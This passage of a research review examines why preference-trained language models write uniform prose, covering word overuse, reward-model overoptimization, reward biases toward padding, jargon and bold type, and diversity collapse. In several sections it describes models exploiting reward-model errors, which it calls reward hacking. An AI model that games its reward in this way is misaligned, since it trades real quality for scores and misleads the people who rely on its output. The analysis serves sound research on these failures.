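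In their second experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025) avoided forcing words into the text. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* describes how they first had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 abstracts. One was the base model, and the other had gone through later training, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the later version's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, although 0.6 per million is only about one use in the whole sample. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human writers did. Because supervised fine-tuning could also have contributed, the whole change can't be attributed to ratings.

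Next, they had the later version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and discarded those that contained any of the 21 words from the first study. From the rest they chose 30 pairs of abstracts that had the same subject and similar length but differed greatly in how many of the newly identified overused words they contained. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa and the others in Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters there. After removing careless or very fast responses, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

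Juzek and Ward treat this as a clear preference, citing a test with p < 0.01. But that test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 of them and each pair of abstracts received about 135. Their second analysis, which accounts for differences between participants and between pairs, also gives 52.4%. The very small p-value they report for it comes from comparing that figure with zero, when it should be compared with 50%, the value for no preference. The standard error implied by their numbers is about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 56%. The result leans toward the overused words but doesn't rule out indifference.

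Participants chose the word-heavy abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference only after the experiment and call for more data. If the difference is real, participants disliked the word whose use had grown most. They may have learned by then to recognize it as a sign of AI writing, in which case people who rated answers before chatbots became common could have liked it. Experiments with today's participants can't easily show whether they did.

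Even a firm preference for these words would differ from typicality bias, which favors text that is already likely under the base model. The base model hardly ever wrote "nuanced" or "underscore". Sharpening could still make some rare words more common, because a word that is rare overall can be the most likely choice at certain points in a text. But a preference for words that sound learned or careful is a more natural explanation. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text under time pressure may use such words as a quick sign of quality. If so, the same raters might choose differently after reading slowly.

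The measured preference is also small compared with the change in the model. A 52.4% choice rate corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.10. With β = 0.1, the best solution to the training objective would multiply the odds of a word-heavy abstract by about 2.6, but the rate of "underscore" rose 29-fold. The comparison is rough because one figure describes whole abstracts and the other a single word. Still, if ratings caused the increase, either the original raters liked such words much more than these participants did, or training exaggerated the original raters' preference.

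## Do reward models and trained models go beyond what raters prefer?

If training exaggerates what raters like, then past some point a reward model's scores should keep rising while people like the text less. Researchers have studied that point in detail using a second model in place of people, but seldom using people themselves. There is also direct evidence that reward models and people disagree about style, though only some of those disagreements would push a model toward familiar prose.

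### Overoptimization curves

Moderate training on ratings does give people more of what they choose. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred a small feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on examples.

Gao and colleagues studied what happens under heavier optimization. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

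They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score relative to its starting value closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. A larger a means a larger initial gain, and a larger b means the gain turns into a loss sooner. The best place to stop is where the slope of the gold score is zero. With best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at half the distance at which it falls back to its starting value. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at about 37% of that distance, so a developer who trained until the gain was gone would have moved the model almost three times as far as the best stopping point.

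Larger proxy reward models trained on more data reached higher peak gold scores. A KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it acted like early stopping. Gao's team cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

The gold model is also only a proxy for people. It was trained on ratings of ordinary answers, and heavily optimized answers may look very different. A falling gold score could mean that people would like the text less, or that the gold model can no longer score it accurately. Gao's team also notes that reward models' scores are substantially correlated. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate padded answers, the gold score will keep rising after people have started to dislike the padding.

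Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found similar curves for fiction in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a gold model on pairs of human-written Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller models to copy the gold model's choices and used them as judges while training a language model to write stories.

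When the judge was a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before choosing, the story writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. If these ratings use the usual Elo scale, on which a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, the gold model would prefer a story from the peak to one from step 460 about 85% of the time. With an off-the-shelf judge that had no training on story preferences, the writer's rating at that step was slightly higher, at 542. With a trained judge that answered without reasoning, the writer's rating peaked at 961, though such judges agreed with the gold model less often on human-written stories. A judge's accuracy on existing stories was therefore a poor guide to how reliable it would be once training changed the stories.

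The drop from 803 to 501 is the clearest sign so far of overoptimization in creative writing, but it is a drop in predicted Reddit votes. The gold model was trained only on human stories, so it had to extrapolate to score the stories from late in training. Raychev and colleagues don't present their ranking of judges as a result about human judgments of quality, and a small follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive. The ratings also don't show whether the stories became more alike after the peak, so the decline could have little to do with uniformity.

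### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely to protect against errors in the reward if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it.

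Suppose the reference model writes a certain text once in a million answers, and the reward model scores that text 10,000 points too high. A trained model that writes it once in a thousand answers gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.006, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.0006.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty does work. Relaxing it can then raise quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so the proof for light-tailed errors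 may not apply in practice.

Catastrophic Goodhart is a poor explanation for uniform prose. A model that failed this way would write normally almost all the time and occasionally produce something bizarre with an enormous score. Stock phrases and familiar metaphors instead reflect a small shift across many answers, and modest errors in the reward are enough to cause that if they consistently favor the same features.

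### Padding, jargon and bold type

Researchers can look for such errors without a gold model by having reward models and people judge the same pairs of answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to increase the feature, then rewrite those versions to reduce it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because comparing a rewrite with the original answer would have mixed the effect of the feature with other effects of rewriting.

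Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the judges were three of the researchers, because many of the questions required technical knowledge. For the other features, the judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for AI rating work on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants.

Four open reward models contradicted the majority human preference in 39.4% of cases. They scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. They scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. People chose answers with lists about as often as the reward models scored them higher.

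The 39.4% is hard to interpret because the majority vote of three raters is noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement among raters on length, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three raters voting at random would average 75%. Even a reward model that always chose the shorter answer, in line with people's overall preference, would have contradicted the majority in about a third of pairs. The gap between the reward model's 60.1% and people's 33.7% is better evidence, because random voting would bring people's figure close to 50%.

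It is still unclear whether the reward models misrepresent their own raters' preferences, because they were trained on other preference datasets and the people in the experiment were a new group. In a sample of that training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The original raters may have liked technical language more than the people in the experiment did. Or jargon in ordinary answers may tend to accompany real expertise, which people do value, and the reward models may have learned to score the jargon itself, which would be causal Goodhart.

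The same explanation fits length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 50,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In ordinary conversations, a longer answer often contains more information. In the experiment, however, GPT-4o had lengthened the answers without being asked to add anything useful. People can like thorough answers and dislike padding, and a reward model that learned only "longer is better" would reward both.

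Padding and vague generalities are a large part of the style people associate with chatbots, so these errors would make different models sound alike. The errors also favor jargon, which usually means rarer words, so they aren't simply a preference for predictable text. If the Prolific raters are typical, average taste explains the lists in chatbot answers but not the padding.

A reward model can favor the same features as people, but more strongly. Bold type, for example, appeared in 7.6% of the preferred Arena answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also made 200 pairs of answers that differed only in bold type and gave them to seven automatic judges, including GPT-4. Six judges chose the bold version in more than 75% of pairs, and four of those six chose it in at least 95%.

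These win rates don't measure how strong the preference is. A reward model that adds a tiny bonus for bold type will choose the bold version of nearly every otherwise identical answer, just as one with a large bonus would. But even a small bonus matters during training if adding bold type is easier than improving the content. When Zhang, Xiong and their colleagues trained a language model against reward models they had deliberately biased toward bold type or lists, the model used more of whichever format the reward favored. Adding pairs that favored lists, equal to just 0.7% of the dataset, increased how often a reward model chose lists from 51% to 77.5%.

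*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, a 2025 paper, compares the scores that ten reward models give to individual tokens with how common the words are in English. All ten gave higher scores to more common words on a prompt about the "best" thing, and seven did so on a prompt about the "worst" thing. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. They suggest that a reward model may inherit this tendency from its base model. If so, familiar prose could gain an advantage that did not come from raters. But scores for single words are weak evidence about whole stories, and no raters judged the same words. People also tend to like what they have often seen, so the models' scores might match raters' preferences.

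### Judging creative quality

Originality matters more in a short story than length, lists or jargon. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test made of 1,800 pairs of creative texts by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The researchers had first removed texts with bad grammar, factual errors or obvious failures to follow the prompt, as well as pairs with large differences in length. In each remaining pair, at least two of three annotators had agreed on which text was better.

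Reward models that output a single score picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. The three models that wrote out their reasoning first did better, though unevenly. The best reached 81.8% in English, while another reached only 50.3% in Chinese. Two scoring models have almost identical results on the English texts in every genre, which may be a copying error, but leaving one of them out raises the average only to about 53.5%.

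The matching on length may also be looser than it sounds. Among the English texts, the standard deviation of length was about three times as large for preferred texts as for rejected ones. Ying and colleagues see this as a sign that good writing varies in length, but it also means length could still have influenced some of the scores.

The 11 annotators had experience judging creative work and eight hours of training each. Their scoring guide reserved the top mark for original writing, with a lower mark for competent but predictable texts and a still lower one for formulaic texts. A reward model that strongly and consistently favored formulaic writing should therefore score well below 50% on this test. Most of the scoring models were close to 50%, so their errors look more like noise than a general preference for familiar writing. English fiction may be an exception, since two of the four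 models scored 33.9% there, but these are the two with nearly identical results.

A low score also doesn't show that a reward model misrepresents ordinary raters' preferences, because the benchmark doesn't include their judgments. If general readers preferred the predictable story in half of these pairs, a perfect model of their taste would score 50%. The benchmark is good evidence that common reward models can't recognize what trained annotators value, which matters to a developer who wants original fiction, but it is weak evidence that training has gone beyond average taste.

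Jiang and colleagues measured average taste more carefully, with 25 independent raters for each item. They collected 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons between pairs of answers to 50 open-ended prompts. They then compared the scores from six reward models with the average human rating. The two correlated less strongly for answers that raters disagreed about and for answers of similar quality.

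Some of this decline would occur even if the reward models were equally accurate on all answers. Suppose a reward model's score is the average human rating plus an independent error with the same standard deviation as the ratings. The correlation between scores and ratings is then 0.71 across all answers, but only 0.45 among answers whose ratings have half that standard deviation, even though the errors are the same size. Jiang's team doesn't report whether the errors favor familiar answers, so this result, too, is evidence only of noise.

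Noise of this kind can still make a model's prose more uniform. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so an error that looks random when compared with people's judgments acts as a fixed preference during training. If raters like two metaphors equally but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher, the best solution to the training objective with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that metaphor over the other by 7.4. But unrelated errors would lead different models to favor different metaphors. Noise could explain why models from different companies all write about rivers only if their reward models shared errors, perhaps because they were trained on the same data or started from similar base models.

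### Prose that is hard to read

If training mainly favored fluency, the newest models should be easy to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models by four developers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They looked for constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading, such as a string of three or more nouns. Another is an inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail."

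All nine models used more of these inanimate subjects and more rare word combinations than human writers did. Most of the models also put related words farther apart and stacked more nouns. The human texts were only rough matches, such as film subtitles for the chats, so Clark and colleagues added a second comparison. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the hard-to-read constructions became less common, especially in chats and coding sessions. Machine translation tends to produce common wording, so it might simplify any text, but it changed the output of two small Llama models much less.

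No readers took part in the study, so the difficulty is an inference from older experiments. It also isn't an inevitable result of progress, since Opus 5.5 scored lower on these measures than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on math and code, where an automatic check rewards correct answers and nobody rates the prose. Models may learn to pack more information into fewer words. To test whether this could happen, the researchers trained a small model to turn event descriptions into sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a KL penalty, the model left out the optional word "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions used in this training, and the omission spread to similar constructions that weren't used. People keep or drop "that" depending on the context. The experiment shows that a length penalty can compress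 a model's grammar, but not that this happened in commercial models.

The finding counts against fluency as a full account of how current models write. Sharpening a model toward text to which the base model assigns high probability should produce fewer rare word combinations, but these models produce more. Average taste isn't a good explanation either, unless raters enjoy prose that takes extra effort to read. The finding doesn't refute typicality bias in ratings, because raters may still favor easy, predictable answers and other stages of training may have the opposite effect.

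All nine models moved away from human writing in the same direction on some measures, so their prose can be alike without being easy to read, though AI prose often has both qualities. A preference for easy text could explain river metaphors and smooth stock phrases, but the newer mannerisms may be side effects of rewards that were not meant to measure good writing.

### Comparisons that are still missing

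None of this work includes the fresh-rater test for creative prose. Human evaluations of writing models usually compare finished systems, not versions of one model from different points in training. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), evaluators compared a model trained with a pairwise reward model against one trained with a conventional scoring model. They judged the first better in 28 cases, equal in 120 and worse in 18, a difference that could easily be chance. *RLMR* (2025) reports human judgments on 200 writing tasks, where a model trained only on a writing reward satisfied evaluators less often than models whose training also rewarded following instructions. These comparisons can't show whether evaluators would have preferred an earlier version of the same model.

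Raychev's experiment would be a good place to start because the researchers saved sample stories every ten steps. Readers could compare stories from the beginning of training, the gold model's peak and step 460. If they preferred the stories from the peak, the later decline would be real overoptimization. If they preferred the last stories, the gold model would have scored those stories too low. Researchers would also need to measure how similar the stories are at each step to tell whether readers were reacting to uniform prose or to something else.

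## Can training make prose uniform even when the reward is accurate?

A reward model can predict raters' choices perfectly while the trained model writes nearly the same thing every time. Training is designed to raise the average reward, not to reproduce the spread of raters' choices, and the average is highest when every answer is the top-scoring one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a KL penalty the model collapses in this way even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A KL penalty prevents total collapse, but how much variety remains depends on the penalty's strength, β.

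### From a 60% preference to a 98% habit

Suppose 60% of raters prefer style A to style B, and the reference model writes the two styles equally often. An accurate Bradley–Terry reward scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The best solution to the training objective then favors A by odds of exp(0.405/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5:1 and the model writes A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58:1. With β = 0.01, they are about 4 × 10^17 to 1, and the model almost never writes B.

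Even a 51% preference can have this effect if β is small enough. The table gives the share of answers in style A:

| β | 51% of raters prefer A | 60% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 98% | nearly 100% |

The fresh-rater test would not catch this because it doesn't measure variety. Raters' taste explains why the model favors A, but not why B has almost vanished. To detect this cause, researchers would have to keep the reward fixed, vary β and count how often each style appears.

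Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran a similar experiment with questions about values, such as individualism against collectivism. They trained models to favor one side, and both longer training and a weaker KL penalty made that side more dominant in ordinary answers, including on topics left out of training. In most runs the training signal always favored the same side, so some dominance was the correct result. But in other runs they reversed 45% of the preference labels, leaving only a slim majority for the favored side, and they report that it still came to dominate across their training setups. No comparable experiment exists for prose style.

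### Reward gaps and starting odds

GX-Chen and colleagues analyze the best solution by comparing any two answers, which removes the constant Z(x):

ln(π\*(A)/π\*(B)) = ln(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

The last term makes the ratio of two answers' probabilities grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two answers that started out equally likely more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

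If two answers have the same reward, the last term is zero whatever β is, and the trained model keeps the reference model's imbalance between them. Suppose the reference model writes the river metaphor four times as often as the weaver, and raters like them equally. At the optimum, the trained model still writes the river four times as often. So a perfectly accurate reward preserves any narrowness left by supervised fine-tuning, and if raters also lean toward typical text, the exponent γ increases it. Some developers reverse the direction of the KL penalty to try to cover more answers, but this doesn't change the ratio between equally rewarded answers either.

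In one test, GX-Chen's team trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favored from the start. The formula explains why 1 stayed ahead, but not why some runs settled on 2. The best solution never favors the initially rarer of two equally rewarded answers, so something in the course of training must have contributed to those runs.

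Their remedy changes the reward of every answer above a chosen quality threshold. It takes as an anchor z the good answer that the reference model is most likely to write, and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β(ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

Substituting this into the best solution cancels π_ref(y), so all the good answers become equally likely. In the river example with β = 0.1, the weaver's reward must be 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, higher than the river's. The method also erases mild preferences among good answers, so a 60/40 split becomes 50/50.

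With this change, many runs of the number test produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The results for creative requests were less clear. Using a small Qwen chat model and a learned reward, the team compared two versions of the method with the standard algorithm it modifies. The average number of functionally different answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14 in one version and 4.62 in the other, with standard errors of about 0.25. The new answers also scored higher on a second reward model that was not used in training. But the average distance between answers' embeddings was 0.186 and 0.193 for the two versions, compared with 0.192 for standard training and 0.220 before training. This may be because some ideas can be worded in many more ways than others, so giving every good text the same probability doesn't give every good idea the same probability.

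### Matching the raters' proportions

Training could also aim to match the split among raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a preference-matching model as one that writes each answer with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward. If 60% of raters prefer style A and 40% prefer style B, the model writes in style A 60% of the time. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for cases where a model virtually ignores a minority preference that the reward accurately reflects.

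Standard training matches the raters' split only if β = 1 and the reference model writes all the options equally often. If the reference model writes A 10% of the time, the optimal model at β = 1 writes it 14% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer it. If the reference model writes A 90% of the time, the optimal model writes it 93% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues derive a replacement for the KL penalty that removes this dependence. Training maximizes the average of r(x, y) − ln π(y | x), where the term −ln π(y | x) is a bonus for unlikely answers. Its average is the entropy of the model's output, a standard measure of randomness. The model that maximizes this objective is exactly the preference-matching model.

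With this change, nothing keeps the model's text readable. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model may not score them low enough. Trained this way, OPT-1.3B, a small 2022 model, had a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for each token) of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. Xiao's team therefore applied the new term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

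This version reduced the mismatch between Llama 2's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, measured as a KL divergence. However, the answers became more than twice as long, and their entropy, the paper's measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

Matching the raters' split is also the right aim only if the split reflects taste. Xiao and colleagues limit matching to requests with no single correct answer. Even for these requests, some of the 40% who chose B may have misread or hurried, and a matching model would reproduce their mistakes. A single reward can't distinguish careless raters from those with different tastes.

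### Feedback during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how training gets to its solution. A model learns only from answers it produces, so a common answer gets more reinforcement than an equally good rare one. For a simplified model without a KL penalty, they show that

rate of change of ln(p_A/p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

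Here p is the current probability of an answer, and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward.

Suppose a model writes one good metaphor 20% of the time, an equally good one 10% of the time and something worse the other 70%. Good answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. According to the equation, by the time the worse answers have fallen to 1%, the ratio between the two good metaphors has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1. The optimal policy with a KL penalty would keep it at 2:1. The ratio then grows more slowly, because a good answer's advantage equals the share of worse answers that remain. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, but in this example the last stages of collapse would take a very long time.

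One proposed method divides each answer's reward by its current probability, estimated from how often it appears in a batch of samples. This cancels the advantage of being common, so each answer's share of the model's output becomes proportional to its reward. On three reasoning tasks with many valid solutions, the share of solutions that the trained model could find rose from 16% to 44%, 32% to 90%, and 10% to 61%.

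They did not test prose, which would be harder because two sampled stories are almost never identical. Counting exact repeats would therefore reveal nothing, and someone would first have to decide which stories count as the same. Bradley–Terry scores also have no natural zero. Rewards of 1 and 2 give proportional shares of 33% and 67%, but adding 10 to both gives 48% and 52%, even though every preference stays the same.

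*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more drastic failure. The paper mainly studies a training method that, unlike standard DPO, has no reference model and uses only the differences between the scores of better and worse answers. Training therefore barely penalizes a change that lowers all the scores together. In the experiments, a shared shift of this kind built up inside the model and could raise the probability of a single token at every position. A Llama 2 model trained on ranked driving decisions put the right answer first in 99.5% of unseen lists, yet almost all the text it wrote degenerated into repeating one meaningless fragment.

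Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under this method, most of them onto one token and a few onto variants of one word. Standard DPO runs had a weaker version of the shift but did not collapse. Collapse is a different problem from polished, familiar prose, and any developer would notice it. But across 17 runs on a general preference dataset, the better a model ranked new answers, the less often two public reward models scored its writing above the base model's.

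### Where variety disappears

Early experiments suggested that prose loses diversity during the stage that optimizes the reward. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that supervised fine-tuning maintained diversity, but the reinforcement learning from human feedback that followed notably reduced it.

Newer models often lose variety earlier. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers released copies from every stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

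| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on data from more sources, which restored some of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of it again. Training data can therefore reduce a model's variety before any reward is involved, and broader data can partly reverse the loss.

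The reinforcement learning used automatic checks and, at least for Think and Instruct, no KL penalty. If Sinha's argument is right, outputs should narrow steadily in this setting, but Think became slightly more varied. On one set of math problems, though, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity during this stage. The average effect may be small because these rewards had little to do with most of the 15 tasks. For example, nothing in the RL-Zero training rewarded good fiction, so we can't infer from its result what an accurate reward for fiction would do.

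For stories, the effective number of different outputs among 16 samples fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct models. GPT-4.1 mini judged their stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half the time. Quality rose as variety fell, but that doesn't prove that one requires the other. The base model is also easy to beat because it isn't trained to follow requests.

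Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from the loss of variety among correct answers, using tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the decline in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test. Stories can't be divided into correct and incorrect ones. Vocabulary was also a poor guide to how similar stories were, because Think's stories used more varied words than the base model's but were much more alike in meaning.

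### Training for variety

Developers can also change which answers the model learns from. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then trains the model to prefer the rarest high-scoring answer to the most common low-scoring one, whereas ordinary DPO would use the best and worst answers. The model therefore learns to favor rarity as well as quality.

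They tested it on a Llama model that gave the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time when asked to invent a person. Their method made the invented people's names, cities and jobs up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO did. They also report a 74.6% increase in story diversity with similar win rates, though one of the story tasks asked only for five keywords to go with a title. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts earlier, training the base model further on varied creative writing before using reinforcement learning to encourage diversity.

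A method from Dierking's team lets the developer choose how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximizes the reward while keeping the model close to that mix. Among answers that express the same perspective, training still favors those with higher rewards. In the team's experiment, the method raised the reward on one value question and moved the balance of views on another closer to the target. The method avoids accidental collapse, but somebody has to choose the proportions, and another language model has to recognize which perspective each answer expresses. A developer could use the same method for story openings or endings if a judge could classify them reliably.

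Most of these methods encourage only the kinds of variety they measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, looked at the type of opening and the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls), two features of stories that word counts and embeddings can miss. Both became more uniform even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

The paper tentatively concludes that training exploits and amplifies preferences implicit in the ratings. This could be the 60/40 problem again. Raters might slightly favor hopeful endings, for example, and training could make those endings nearly universal. But the paper also calls this reward hacking, which suggests that the reward may be partly at fault. Comparing how often raters choose each type of ending with how often the reward model scores it highest would help separate the two causes.

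### When one good answer is enough

When a model writes a single answer for an unknown reader, always using the most popular style is better than using each style as often as readers prefer it. Suppose 60% of readers prefer style A and 40% prefer style B. Writing A every time gives 60% of readers the style they prefer, while writing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time does so for only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

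Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that one might likewise care only about the best output in translation and summarization. But they argue that a model with a full range of answers also provides a measure of its uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

Always choosing the favorite also helps little when the preference is slight. Suppose 51% of readers prefer A and the rest prefer B. Writing A every time suits 51% of readers, while writing A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time suits 50.02% on average, so giving up B entirely suits only about one more reader in a hundred.

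Readers also often want several answers to choose from. If a model writes A 98% of the time and B the rest, the chance of getting at least one B in three separate attempts is only about 6%. If it writes A 60% of the time, the chance rises to about 78%.

A reader who prefers B could ask for it, if the model can still write it. Dierking and colleagues found that this ability can decline too. As training toward one side continued, models increasingly picked that side's answer even when the prompt told them to follow the other. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which of the two answers expressed the requested view. The decline came later when models wrote their own answers.

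Fine-tuning the models only on questions about which answer expressed which view restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. So a model can have a strong default and still follow requests for something else. The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided. The success of Verbalized Sampling with commercial models suggests that these models retain much of the variety they don't show by default.

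*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds this choice into training. The model answers the same request under several numbered roles, such as "role 3", and each answer that passes a quality threshold earns a bonus for differing from the answer most similar to it. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different ones, and the Qwen model it started from named 18. Its average score on general ability tests rose by 10.3 percentage points. The training bonus and one of the main measures of success both use distances between embeddings, so the results may overstate how different the answers would seem to a reader. People who want only the favorite can still get it, because the model gives a single standard answer when the prompt leaves out the role number.

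## Whose taste do the ratings represent?

If models write what the average rater likes, their prose depends on who the raters are. Readers with professional training in writing and educated readers without it often choose differently between the same two passages, so a reward that accurately reflects one group's taste can be wrong for the other.

### Experts and general readers on the same passages

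Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 expert readers and 516 general readers to judge the same pairs of passages. The experts came from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The general readers were college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific. In each pair, a language model wrote one passage and one of the experts wrote the other. Both passages imitated the same well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie, in at most 450 words. No expert judged their own work, and readers didn't know which passage was which.

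In the first condition, three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same prompt as the human writers. The prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content. In the second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers judged which passage in each pair was better written and which was closer in style to the author's original, which they could see. Three experts and about 20 general readers answered each question for every pair, making 10,920 judgments in all.

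The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds ratio is the odds that a reader chose the AI passage divided by the odds that a reader chose the human one, so a ratio above 1 favors the AI. Because readers had to choose one of the two, the ratio works out as the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 1.82 therefore means odds of about 1.35 to 1, or a 57% chance of choosing the AI, and not the 65% that a quick reading would suggest. The table gives each ratio with the corresponding chance of choosing the AI passage:

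| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

For the prompted models, the experts and general readers disagree about which passage is better written. A reward that scored these models above the MFA writers would fairly reflect the general readers' taste but be seriously wrong by the experts' standard. General readers outside Prolific probably lean toward AI too. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text. However, all the models in the experiment are several generations old, and either group might judge newer ones differently.

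Experts also agreed with one another more than general readers did about the quality of the prompted passages. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. If two readers would agree half the time by chance, these values mean that two experts agreed about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%.

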